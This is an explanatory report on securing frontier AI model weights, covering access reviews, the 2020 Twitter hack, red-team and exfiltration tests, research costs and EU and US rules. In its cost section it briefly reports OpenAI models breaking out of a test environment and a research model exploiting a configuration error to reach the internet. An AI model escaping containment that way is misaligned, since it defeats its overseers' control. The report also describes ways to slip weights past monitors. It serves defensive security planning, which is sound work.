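Administrators often set up a new employee by copying a colleague's profile, which passes on every permission the colleague has accumulated. If a developer has 1,000 staff, each with 50 permissions of which they no longer need 10, hiring another 1,000 people this way creates 10,000 more unneeded permissions. Fast growth also means more transfers and more new managers, who may not know what the older permissions are for.

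*Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026), a dissertation on managing identities and access, lists other causes of excess permissions, including mistaken changes, outdated rules and grants that were too generous from the start. Attribute rules that check an engineer's current run prevent some of these permissions from building up, as long as personnel records are up to date.

### How to carry out a review

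A review of access to the weights can follow four steps:

1. Produce a list of effective access from the access graph, including indirect routes and people who are only eligible to request access.
2. Ask two people about each entry. The manager knows whether the employee still does the work. The owner of the resource knows what the permission allows and whether a narrower one would do.
3. Remove every permission that the two of them don't both confirm by the deadline.
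4. Check that the removal took effect.

Removing access by default will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The developer can suspend a permission for two weeks before deleting it, so staff can restore it in minutes if a program fails. Nobody should confirm their own access, and someone outside the permissions team has to review that team's access.

A removal can fail without anyone noticing. The employee may belong to a second group with the same permission, or a job they started may still be running. If software rebuilds the group from personnel records every night, it may restore the deleted name. The developer should therefore produce the list again the next day and use a test account with the same group memberships to try a sample of the removed permissions.

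*Guidelines for system access* (2026), part of Australia's *Information security manual*, requires a record of who authorized each person's access, when they got it and when someone last reviewed it. Since September 2026, it has also required a register of AI agents that lists each agent's owner, purpose and credentials, and the tools and data it can use. A reviewer can start with the agents whose owners have left the organization.

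### Why reviewers approve almost everything

A manager with 2,000 entries to review needs more than five and a half hours at 10 seconds each, or more than 33 hours at a minute each. Ten seconds is enough to read a name such as "ckpt-r12-fwd-ro" but not to find out what it allows, so the manager may select everything and click "approve".

The manager also has a reason to approve when in doubt, because staff complain about missing permissions but not about unneeded ones. According to *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), which drew on interviews, reviews also suffer from technical complexity, human error and exceptional cases. For example, an employee covering for a colleague on leave may need permissions that don't match their job.

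Frequent reviews can make this worse. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that most organizations have to hold a review only once a year, but some hold one every quarter because they expect too few managers to take part. A large organization may not finish one review before the next begins.

There are few figures on how well reviewers do. Baumer and colleagues asked ten experienced practitioners in Germany what share of permissions in medium and large organizations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes a real review in which the reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions.

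For 2,000 entries, these figures would mean 456 excessive permissions and 24 removals. Even if every removal were correct, the reviewers would have found about 5% of the excessive permissions. But the 22.8% is an estimate for organizations in general, and the organization in the case study may have had fewer excessive permissions. Two of the four people who wrote the 2024 paper, including Kern, also work for Nexis, which sells access-management software.

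Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge reviewers. If 22.8% of permissions are excessive, someone who approves everything without reading is right 77.2% of the time. A developer needs to measure both the share of excessive permissions that reviewers remove and the share of necessary ones that they remove.

Neither is easy to measure because, as Kern points out, organizations rarely have a structured record of who should have access to what. The invented developer could plant false entries in the review list, such as a permission for a project an employee never worked on, and count how many the reviewers reject. The entries would exist only on the list, so nobody would get extra access.

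Baumer and colleagues tested whether preset answers help people review permissions. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security, a one-page description of an imaginary marketing department and asked them to review its permissions. The form came with every answer set to "accept", every answer set to "reject", or no preset answers. The presets significantly changed how many permissions people revoked, saved time and reduced stress. But Baumer and colleagues concluded that improving the overall quality of reviews needs more advanced methods. Someone who trusts a preset "reject" may remove necessary permissions as well as unnecessary ones. Unlike real managers, the participants also had a document from which they could work out every correct answer.

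A shorter list may help more. Suppose the 110 people who can reach the invented developer's weights have four relevant permissions each, or 440 in total. If 15 managers divide the review equally, each checks about 29 permissions, which takes about an hour at two minutes per permission. The developer can review these every quarter and the thousands of less sensitive permissions every year.

### Removing access without waiting for a review

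Some permissions can end without anyone having to judge them. Expiry dates suit temporary projects, whose end is roughly known at the start. Removing permissions after a period without use catches those that everyone has forgotten. A job change can trigger a review of all the employee's permissions, or remove them all so that the new manager has to request what the new job needs.

Suppose 22 of the 110 people change jobs each year, at random times, and stop needing or using the weights. The table compares how long they would keep their access, assuming reviewers find every case.

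| Method | Average time that unneeded access lasts | People who have it at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 6 months | 11 |
| Quarterly review | 6 weeks | 3 |
| Expiry every 90 days unless someone renews it | 45 days | 3 |
| Removal after 45 days without use | 45 days | 3 |
| Removal on the day of the job change | Less than a day | Almost none |

If reviewers catch only half of the cases each time, the average for quarterly reviews rises to four and a half months, and about eight people have unneeded access at any one time.

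Australia's *Guidelines for system access* require organizations to remove or suspend access the same day someone stops having a legitimate need for it, and to disable it after 45 days without use. Organizations must also disable privileged access, which can change or bypass security controls, after 12 months unless someone confirms that it is still necessary.

Each rule has gaps. The 45-day rule does not stop a thief who uses a stolen account every week, and staff can keep a permission they don't need by signing in once a month. Without exceptions, the rule would also disable an emergency account that staff use only in drills every 90 days, so the developer would have to hold the drills more often or exempt the account. Removal on a job change works only if the personnel system records the change, and it may not record an employee's six-week loan to another team.

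A developer may need to remove an employee's access before the person leaves. According to Representative Comer's office (2020), a disgruntled Twitter employee deleted President Trump's account in 2017 on his last day at the company. Removing his access when his employment ended would have been too late. A developer could remove access to the weights when someone gives notice, even if the person works for another month.

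### Twitter's account tools in 2020

Three years later, outsiders used Twitter's internal tools to take over well-known accounts. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated because the victims included cryptocurrency companies it regulates.

According to IT World Canada, the attack began on July 14, 2020, when the attackers phoned employees, pretended to be the company's help desk, and directed them to a fake copy of the company's sign-in page. As employees entered their passwords, the attackers typed them into the real page. This triggered the usual second check, which some employees completed.

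The first victim had no access to the tools the attackers wanted, according to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*. The attackers used that person's login to explore the internal network and find out which employees had access, then targeted those employees the next day. In total, four employees gave up their sign-in details, according to the findings summarized in Cooley's (2020) *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*. The attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 of them, including Joe Biden's and Bill Gates's, and stole about $118,000 in bitcoin.

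The regulator found that more than 1,000 Twitter employees could use the internal tools, for work such as maintaining accounts and reviewing content. Two other counts included contractors. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) reports that two former employees put the number at over 1,000. Representative Comer's office cited an estimate of nearly 1,500 and said Twitter couldn't answer basic questions about employee access.

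A Twitter spokeswoman said staff and contractors had only the tools they needed for their jobs (Claims Journal, 2020). That could be true of all 1,000 and still leave the company exposed. Someone who reviews posts needs to see an account but not to reset its password. Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Menn and colleagues that Twitter should have divided the duties and required more than one person for the most sensitive changes.

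After Trump's account was deleted, Twitter let far fewer people reach the accounts of national leaders. Menn and colleagues suggest this may be why the attackers took over Biden's account but not Trump's. The evidence is circumstantial, since the attackers may not have tried to take over Trump's.

After the attack, Twitter reduced the number of employees with access to the tools, even though this slowed some of their work, according to IT World Canada. If 1,000 people could do without some of their access within weeks of the attack, earlier reviews had probably approved too much access or had never been done.

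### Zatko's disclosure and Twitter's reply

After the attack, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security expert, to lead its security, then fired him in January 2022. That summer he sent US authorities a disclosure of about 200 pages. O'Sullivan, Duffy and Fung reported in *Ex-Twitter exec blows the whistle, alleging reckless and negligent cybersecurity policies* his claim that roughly half the workforce, or thousands of people, had access to some critical controls. He also alleged that all engineers could get into the production environment, the live systems that run the service, and that nobody logged what they did there.

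In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Zatko (2022) added that every engineer received this access on joining. Many engineers told him that anyone with it could work out how to post as any user. He also described the logging as insufficient or insufficiently monitored, which is a weaker claim than saying there was none.

Twitter called the disclosure a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and said it had fired Zatko for poor performance. It told O'Sullivan and colleagues that people on its engineering and product teams could enter the production environment only with a specific business justification. Automated checks kept out laptops with outdated software, and changes to the live product needed a code review.

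Twitter did not say in its reply how many people had access, and its description is compatible with Zatko's if the company accepted "works as an engineer" as a justification. Zatko had a dispute with his former employer and was partly repeating what colleagues had told him. But in 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had already objected that too many Twitter employees had access to the company's central controls.

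Zatko's answers also suggest why a review alone might not have helped. According to Zatko, Twitter had no proper test environment, so engineers tested their work on the live service with real data. Removing their access would have stopped them from working. Zatko and another executive pushed for a test environment but met resistance, and the engineering department didn't treat it as a priority. An AI developer has the same problem if its researchers can debug only by loading real weight files. It has to provide reviewed functions or a small test model before it can remove the permissions.

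The 2020 cuts applied to the support tools, which gave access to users' accounts separately from the production environment. If Zatko was right, Twitter narrowed the route the attackers had used but left the production environment open to every engineer.

### Giving testers an employee's account

A developer can look for such routes by hiring outside testers, often called a red team, and giving them a working employee account. A patient attacker will eventually steal a password, so the testers don't need to spend days doing the same. They then try to reach a harmless file that the developer has stored and protected exactly like the weights.

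At least one of the accounts should belong to someone with no access to the weights, such as a recruiter, because the Twitter attackers started by stealing an account that was of little direct use. Another could belong to one of the 90 engineers who write the training code. The testers record every step, and the developer compares their route with its access graph. If the route isn't on the graph, the list of 110 people is incomplete.

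RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights can serve as a test plan. RAND included an attack only if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said that cases exist but aren't public. If testers fail to steal the weights, that is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because two testers working for two weeks are closer to the attackers SL2 is meant to stop than to the ten experienced people with several months whom SL3 should stop.

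### Decoy weight files

A decoy is a file that looks like valuable weights but which nobody has a reason to open. It might hold random numbers in the right format, under a name such as "run 14, final". Any attempt to read it sets off an alarm. Backup software and the developer's own searches for stray copies read every file, so the security team has to account for them, or it will get so many false alarms that it learns to ignore them.

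How well a decoy works depends on what the thief knows. If the developer adds 10 decoys to its 90 real checkpoints and a thief picks one file at random, the chance of an alarm is 10%. A thief who copies everything will certainly set it off. But an engineer who worked on the training run knows which checkpoint is best and will copy only that one. An outsider who reads internal messages may also recognize a decoy, because there are no tickets or training jobs for it. The developer can add plausible tickets and tell only the log team about the decoys.

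Decoys are therefore most useful against outsiders exploring the network and insiders looking at projects other than their own. They don't detect someone who takes the real weights through an approved session.

### Trying to remove the weights

The most direct test is to try to copy a large file out of the protected systems and see who notices. The file should be the same size as the weights but contain random numbers, because copying out the real weights would create the kind of copy the developer wants to prevent. Only a few people should know the date of the test, so that the staff who watch for alarms aren't unusually alert.

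Suppose a tester starts an upload at one gigabit per second. The monitoring software raises an alarm after 5 minutes, and the person on duty cuts the connection 20 minutes later. By then 188 GB has left, or three quarters of the 250 GB four-bit copy. The alarm worked, but the response was almost too slow to keep the full copy from leaving. A limit enforced by hardware would stop the upload without waiting for a person to respond.

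The tester should also try slower methods that a monitor looking for sudden large transfers may miss, such as sending 1 GB a day through an evaluation job or spreading the data over several accounts. At 1 GB a day, the four-bit copy would take 250 days to send out, so the test only needs to show whether anyone notices within the first few weeks.

### Five figures to track each month

The results become more useful when the developer records them in the same way every month. The invented developer might review a third of the permissions each month, add ten false entries to each batch, and track these figures:

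| Measure | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| People with effective access to the weights (able to act alone) | 110 (28) | 96 (20) |
| People who used that access in the past 45 days | 67 (61%) | 67 (70%) |
| Longest time from a job change to confirmed removal | 34 days | 3 days |
| False entries that reviewers rejected | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Data that left in a removal test before someone stopped it | 188 GB | 45 GB |

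The first two rows suggest that the developer removed access from 14 people who weren't using it. The developer should count service accounts and AI agents in the same way but report them separately. The improvement in the fourth row could easily be chance, since at ten entries a month a trend would take several months to show.

The figures should cover every system that holds weights. Zatko alleged that when the Federal Trade Commission asked about a weakness, Twitter would describe one narrow case it had fixed as if the fix applied everywhere. He recommended demanding data that outsiders can verify and represents the whole company.

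A figure can also get worse because the testing has improved. If the testers find a new route to the weights, the first row may jump from 96 people to 130 although nobody has received new permissions. The developer should write the reason next to the number, so that managers don't blame the people who found the route.

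## What access limits cost researchers and how to reduce the cost

The invented developer's monthly figures measure how well its access limits work, but not how much research they slow down or prevent. Without knowing this, a developer may judge controls by how much staff complain, and so drop useful ones or keep wasteful ones.

### Where the time goes

Waiting for approval is the easiest cost to measure, because the approval program already records when each request arrives and when someone answers it.

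The time lost to interruptions is harder to measure than the time spent waiting for access. A researcher whose session ends in the middle of debugging has to request access again, reload the model and work out where they were, so a 20-minute wait can easily lead to an hour of lost work.

Some tools stop working under access limits, so researchers have to rewrite their experiments or give them up. Teams that share less may repeat each other's mistakes or never combine related ideas. They won't know what they missed, so no log can record it. Building and maintaining the controls also takes engineers' time away from other work.

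### An estimate of the waiting time

Suppose the invented developer requires approval for all its sensitive research systems, and 300 researchers make three requests a week each. If each request costs the researcher 20 minutes, the total is:

```
300 × 3 × 20 minutes = 18,000 minutes = 300 hours a week
```

That equals about 7.5 full-time jobs, or 2.5% of the researchers' working time. Now suppose a program approves 80% of the requests automatically in one minute, and the rest still take 20:

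```
(720 × 1 minute) + (180 × 20 minutes) = 4,320 minutes = 72 hours a week
```

The loss falls to fewer than two full-time jobs, or 0.6% of working time.

The estimate leaves out the approvers' time, which would come to 30 hours a week for 900 requests at two minutes each. It also leaves out idle hardware. If a tenth of the requests each hold up a job that has reserved 512 chips at $3 per chip per hour, the 20-minute waits would waste about $46,000 a week. Automatic approval would cut that to about $11,000. But a researcher who can do something else during the wait loses less than estimated.

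The 20 minutes is an assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI have described how staff request access, but neither has published how long staff wait for it.

The time researchers lose depends largely on how many systems need approval. In the earlier example, only 60 people ran reviewed functions on the weights, with four sessions a month each. At 20 minutes per request, they would together lose about 18 hours a week. Most of the 300 hours would therefore come from extending the rule to people and systems further from the weights, so a developer can keep strict approval for the weights and still avoid most of the delay.

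### Why interpretability and debugging suffer most

The limits hardly affect testers who need only the model's answers, but they do affect interpretability researchers, who study activations. These are the numbers a model calculates between input and output. TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library, loads the whole model into the researcher's own program. The researcher then attaches small functions called hooks, which read or change the activations at a chosen point. Since the program has the weights in its memory, one more line of code can save them to a file.

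Running the experiment on a protected server solves only part of the problem, because activations are large. Suppose the invented developer's 500-billion-parameter model has 150 layers (the successive stages of its calculations), and each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a single token take up about 4.9 MB. RAND's suggested quota of 1 GB a month would cover the activations for about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words of English, while an experiment may need millions of tokens.

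The analysis therefore has to run where the weights are stored and send out only a result, such as a chart. That works well for methods the security team has already reviewed. But interpretability is a young field, and researchers often invent methods as they go, so the function they need may not exist yet.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter still, because it confines this research to the weight enclaves, where untested and unsigned code is banned.

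Access limits can slow debugging greatly because it consists of many short attempts. An engineer who finds a fault after 20 attempts of two minutes each has spent 40 minutes. If every attempt first needs 30 minutes of testing and signing, the same search takes 10 hours and 40 minutes. An AI developer could instead let the engineer work interactively while a randomly chosen colleague closely inspects every command, but this takes up two people's time. If the office also has no internet connection, neither of them can look up an error message online.

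Researchers use interpretability to check whether models are safe, so badly designed limits could slow safety research more than work on making models more capable. OpenAI took account of this in August 2026 by giving priority to safety and alignment work (making models behave as intended) as it moved research into more secure environments.

### What the controls cost Anthropic and OpenAI

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its use of AI agents had outgrown traditional access controls. Staff reduced the number of accounts with standing access, set the computing clusters to block all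 outgoing traffic by default, and retired old shared services.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

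If all 150 engineers worked on this for ten weeks, they spent 60,000 hours. The invented developer's researchers would take almost four years to lose that much time waiting for approvals. The comparison is rough, because reliability and privacy accounted for part of the work, but it suggests that building the controls can take far more time than using them. Anthropic's account doesn't include an estimate of how much research the effort delayed.

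OpenAI's earlier restrictions show how sharing less hinders researchers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, about a practice called "tenting". Only staff admitted to a project could discuss it or see its code and data. OpenAI used tenting for important projects such as o1, a model it developed in 2024.

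The tents reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that they frustrated some teams. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said that more people later got access to just the parts they needed. All-or-nothing access is also a security problem, because someone who needs one file gets the whole project. Neither article gives a figure for the lost time.

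After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then checked the jobs one by one. In August it said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs involving its Astra model were still on hold.

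OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors, although this varies a lot. At that rate, a project that runs models on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more to monitor them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outside experts estimated the computing costs of investigating the July incident at between $4 million and $15 million. The total cost is unknown.

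OpenAI designed these safeguards mainly to contain AI models. Limits on staff access would probably take fewer resources, since they don't require a second model to monitor the first.

### How people get around slow controls

A control that takes too much of people's time can also make the weights less secure, because staff find ways around it. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse found that office workers who had to remember many passwords, or change them often, wrote them down. According to more recent figures cited by RAND, 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes and 62% share them by text message or email.

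Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where staff have urgent work and strict access rules. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and described dozens of workarounds. Some workers put foam cups over the sensors that log people out when they walk away, so that they could get back to their patients without signing in again.

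AI researchers have different tools and deadlines, so the figures may not apply to them. But a researcher who expects a long wait might request eight hours of access for a two-hour job, leave a session open overnight, or use a colleague's session. The worst workaround would be to save a checkpoint on an ordinary server to avoid having to ask again. This would leave an unprotected copy of the weights outside the system, and the approval log would show fewer requests, which could be mistaken for less need.

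Security staff therefore need to hear about workarounds, and they won't if the first person to admit one is punished. The hypothetical developer could ask researchers every few months which control they avoid most often and why. It would still have to remove any stray copies of the weights immediately.

### The dispute over security and speed

The argument for accepting less security is that a developer that slows down alone may fall behind a rival that takes fewer precautions, and so lose customers and influence over how the technology develops. Some precautions may also achieve very little, since a few of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

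People who favor stricter limits reply that working faster gives a developer little advantage if a thief can take the weights and catch up at once, without paying for the training. RAND argued in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require much more investment than developers seemed likely to make.

RAND says SL4 already requires much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their estimates of how useful, necessary and expensive these measures would be varied widely. The disagreement was therefore partly about facts, and published measurements could settle some of it.

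A rough calculation shows which facts matter. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. A control is then worth its cost if the days of progress it is expected to save exceed the days it takes away:

| Slowdown from the control | Progress lost per year | Reduction in the yearly chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9 days | 5 percentage points |
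| 10% | 37 days | 20 percentage points |
| 25% | 91 days | 50 percentage points |

In the earlier example, cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 50 lowered the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 39% to 5%. If every compromise led to a theft, that cut would be worth even a 10% slowdown in research. Going from 50 to 20 people lowered the chance by only about three percentage points, which wouldn't justify even a 2.5% slowdown.

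The table counts only the developer's lead over the thief. If the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the same cost. But most of the benefit would go to people outside the company, so a developer that considers only its own interests will tend to spend too little on security. The calculation could also overstate the cost, because progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers' hours.

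If every developer accepted the same access limits, none would fall behind because of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments, so a careful company can't count on its rivals to accept similar limits. According to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Anthropic also wants the industry to have a lawful and verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. Both statements concern AI development in general, but the same reasoning applies to delays caused by protecting weights.

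OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its newest model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

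Johnson describes this as a delay to the model's release, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says it applies to training and will last at least six weeks. Either way, the delay is far longer than the nine days a year the invented developer might lose to approvals. The companies were mainly worried about what their models might do, so they may be less willing to accept delays to protect weights from theft.

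The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to let developers prepare the slowest parts early and then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Researchers wouldn't have to work under the strictest daily rules until a model needed them. But a developer might recognize the danger too late, and a thief could copy the weights during those six months.

### Stand-in models

Much debugging doesn't need the real weights. The invented developer could train a 2 GB stand-in with one billion parameters and let researchers use any tool they like on it. The stand-in and the large model run on the same code, so researchers can use the stand-in to find ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong file path or two tables of numbers whose sizes don't match.

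Suppose the engineer who needed 20 attempts makes 17 of them on the stand-in, at two minutes each, and only the last three on the real model, at 32 minutes each. The search takes 2 hours and 10 minutes, down from 10 hours and 40 minutes.

Engineers who work on loading a model or splitting it across many chips can use a file of random numbers the same size as the real weights. The model runs about as fast with these numbers, but a thief would gain nothing from them.

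A small stand-in model may lack the behavior a researcher wants to study, and some faults appear only in very large models or on thousands of chips. A stand-in with the same architecture as the real model also reveals that architecture, so it can't leave the company's systems unless the architecture is already public.

### Ready-made tools for common work

For work that needs the real weights, the developer can build reviewed functions before researchers ask for them, using the request log to decide which to build first. If 30% of requests are for the activations at one layer, a function that calculates and summarizes them will help more people than one for a rare experiment.

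Suppose four engineers spend 13 weeks, or 2,080 hours in total, building such a tool. If it saves researchers 100 hours a week, the time saved will match the time spent after about 21 weeks. The team should include someone who does interpretability research, because a tool that returns slightly the wrong thing won't save researchers any time.

NNsight, an open-source library, already lets researchers write an experiment on their own computer and run it on a remote server that holds the model. Its developers built it to share expensive hardware for models with public weights, so an AI company that wanted to keep its weights secret would have to add output limits and restrict which operations the server accepts.

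Outside researchers can also come to the protected systems, so the developer doesn't have to send them anything. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with four outside groups, including the interpretability company Goodfire, and provides for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

### Automatic approval for low-risk requests

The 80% in the estimate helps only if the program picks the right requests. The invented developer could divide them up like this:

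| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Query the ordinary internal version of a model | Nobody, because all staff have permission |
| Run a reviewed function with very small output on one's own project | The program |
| Continue work that a person approved in the past week, with the same ticket, checkpoint and functions | The program |
| Run new code next to the weights | A second person |
| Use a version without safety filters | A second person |
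| Make a full copy | A security engineer and an executive |

Automatic approval removes some protection, because someone who steals a researcher's account could open a session without having to deceive anyone. The program should automatically approve only tools whose output is too small to be worth stealing, and should count all of a person's sessions toward one monthly limit. Without that limit, an attacker could split a large request into many small ones that each qualify.

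People can review a random sample of these automatic approvals afterwards. At 720 a week, a 5% sample is 36 sessions. The approver also has 180 requests a week to read instead of 900, so they may consider each one more carefully.

### Measuring the waits

The developer should record when a researcher submits a request, when they get an answer, and when they can start work. The last two times can differ because the model may take an hour to load after approval.

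The average wait for access hides the longest waits. If 95% of 900 weekly requests take 10 minutes and 5% take three and a half hours, the average is only 20 minutes, but the 45 slow requests account for more than half of the lost time. Adding another approver for the night shift might fix most of those, while speeding up the other 855 would save less time. The developer should therefore track the slowest 5% separately. It should also report waits by team, because the overall average can be good even when the interpretability team's is bad.

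A researcher who knows that an access request will take all afternoon may not make one, and the log won't show the work that was lost. The invented developer could ask a few researchers each month which experiments they dropped or replaced with easier ones because of access limits. The answers won't be precise, but they may show that a control is stopping useful work even when waits are short.

A developer could publish its typical and longest waits for access without revealing how its defenses work, as long as it leaves out the approval rules and system names. Other companies could then replace the 20-minute assumption with a measured figure.

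## What laws and standards require

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States do not cap how many people may have access to a model's weights or how long that access may last. The most detailed measures are in a voluntary EU code. California and New York let each developer write its own security rules and then require it to follow them. General security standards cover permissions more thoroughly, but they were not designed for model weights.

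### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This was expected to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by those who drafted the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice.

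The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes what adequate security involves (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Appendix 4 of its Safety and Security chapter pairs each aim with a measure. These concern access to the weights:

| Aim | Measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage | Access controls on every device that stores weights, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged one |
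| Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorization of only the people and software that need access, enforced by multi-factor sign-in and checked at least every six months |
| Prevent leaks through software | A security review of every interface that can access the weights |
| Make theft harder | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and stolen accounts | A limit on how many people can use interfaces without this hardening |
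| Keep out hostile recruits | Background checks on staff and contractors who have access to the weights or might reasonably obtain it |

The background checks also cover people with access to the systems that manage access. At the invented developer, the checks would cover the four identity administrators as well as the twelve people who can read the storage bucket. They would arguably also cover the 90 engineers, who could obtain the weights by editing the training code. The requirement therefore comes close to covering everyone with effective access.

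Other measures call for encrypting stored weights, confidential computing "as appropriate", and sandboxes (closed environments) that make it harder for a model to copy itself outside them. Companies also have to test their defenses, including through frequent red-teaming and periodic checks of staff integrity.

Appendix 4 calls for a limit on the number of people with access, but it doesn't require that access expire after a session or that a second person approve it. It gives no figure for the limit, so even 500 people could comply. However, a company must also name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures would stop them, which might be hard to do with a limit of 500.

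The six-month check is also fairly loose. In the earlier example, 22 people a year changed jobs and no longer needed their access. With a check every six months, each would keep it for three months on average, so five or six people would have unneeded access at any one time, even if reviewers caught every case.

Companies may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if they justify this to the AI Office. For instance, a developer might argue that permissions that expire after 90 days unless renewed are at least as good as a check every six months.

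The security commitment applies until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers models that the public can use but not download. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. As downloadable models improve, the commitment may therefore stop covering a developer's older models.

### Who has signed the code, and what happens on breach

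The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta isn't on the list. It had announced that it wouldn't sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

A company that doesn't sign the code of practice must still comply with the AI Act, but can show compliance in other ways. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition. The main benefit of signing is predictability, since the European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

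The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them begins a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that skips a six-month check breaks the code, but the Commission can fine it only if it finds a breach of the Act itself.

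### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The calculation threshold is ten times the EU's.

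Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased", which probably covers models that people can query but not download.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost the same, but it requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" these practices, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording might make a one-sentence answer harder to defend, but nobody has tested it yet. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes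 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these rules. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, far below the EU's maximum.

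The rules also differ on when a company has to report stolen weights. Under the EU code, a signatory must report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both require a report of unauthorized access or theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### Why it matters that the states set no minimum

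A California State Assembly committee wrote that an earlier version of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Delaney and colleagues reach the same conclusion about both state laws.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that staff get access to the weights "when their work requires it", while another promises that at most 20 people can copy the weights and that every permission expires within 12 hours. The first developer could give all 110 people in the earlier example standing access and still claim to follow its framework. The second would break the law if it gave a 21st person permission to copy the weights or left one permission active for a day. The second developer has better security but more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises.

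A developer may also redact details from the published version to protect its security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The public might therefore never see the limit of 20. The developer could later raise the limit to 200 without the state's permission. If that change were material, the developer would have to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

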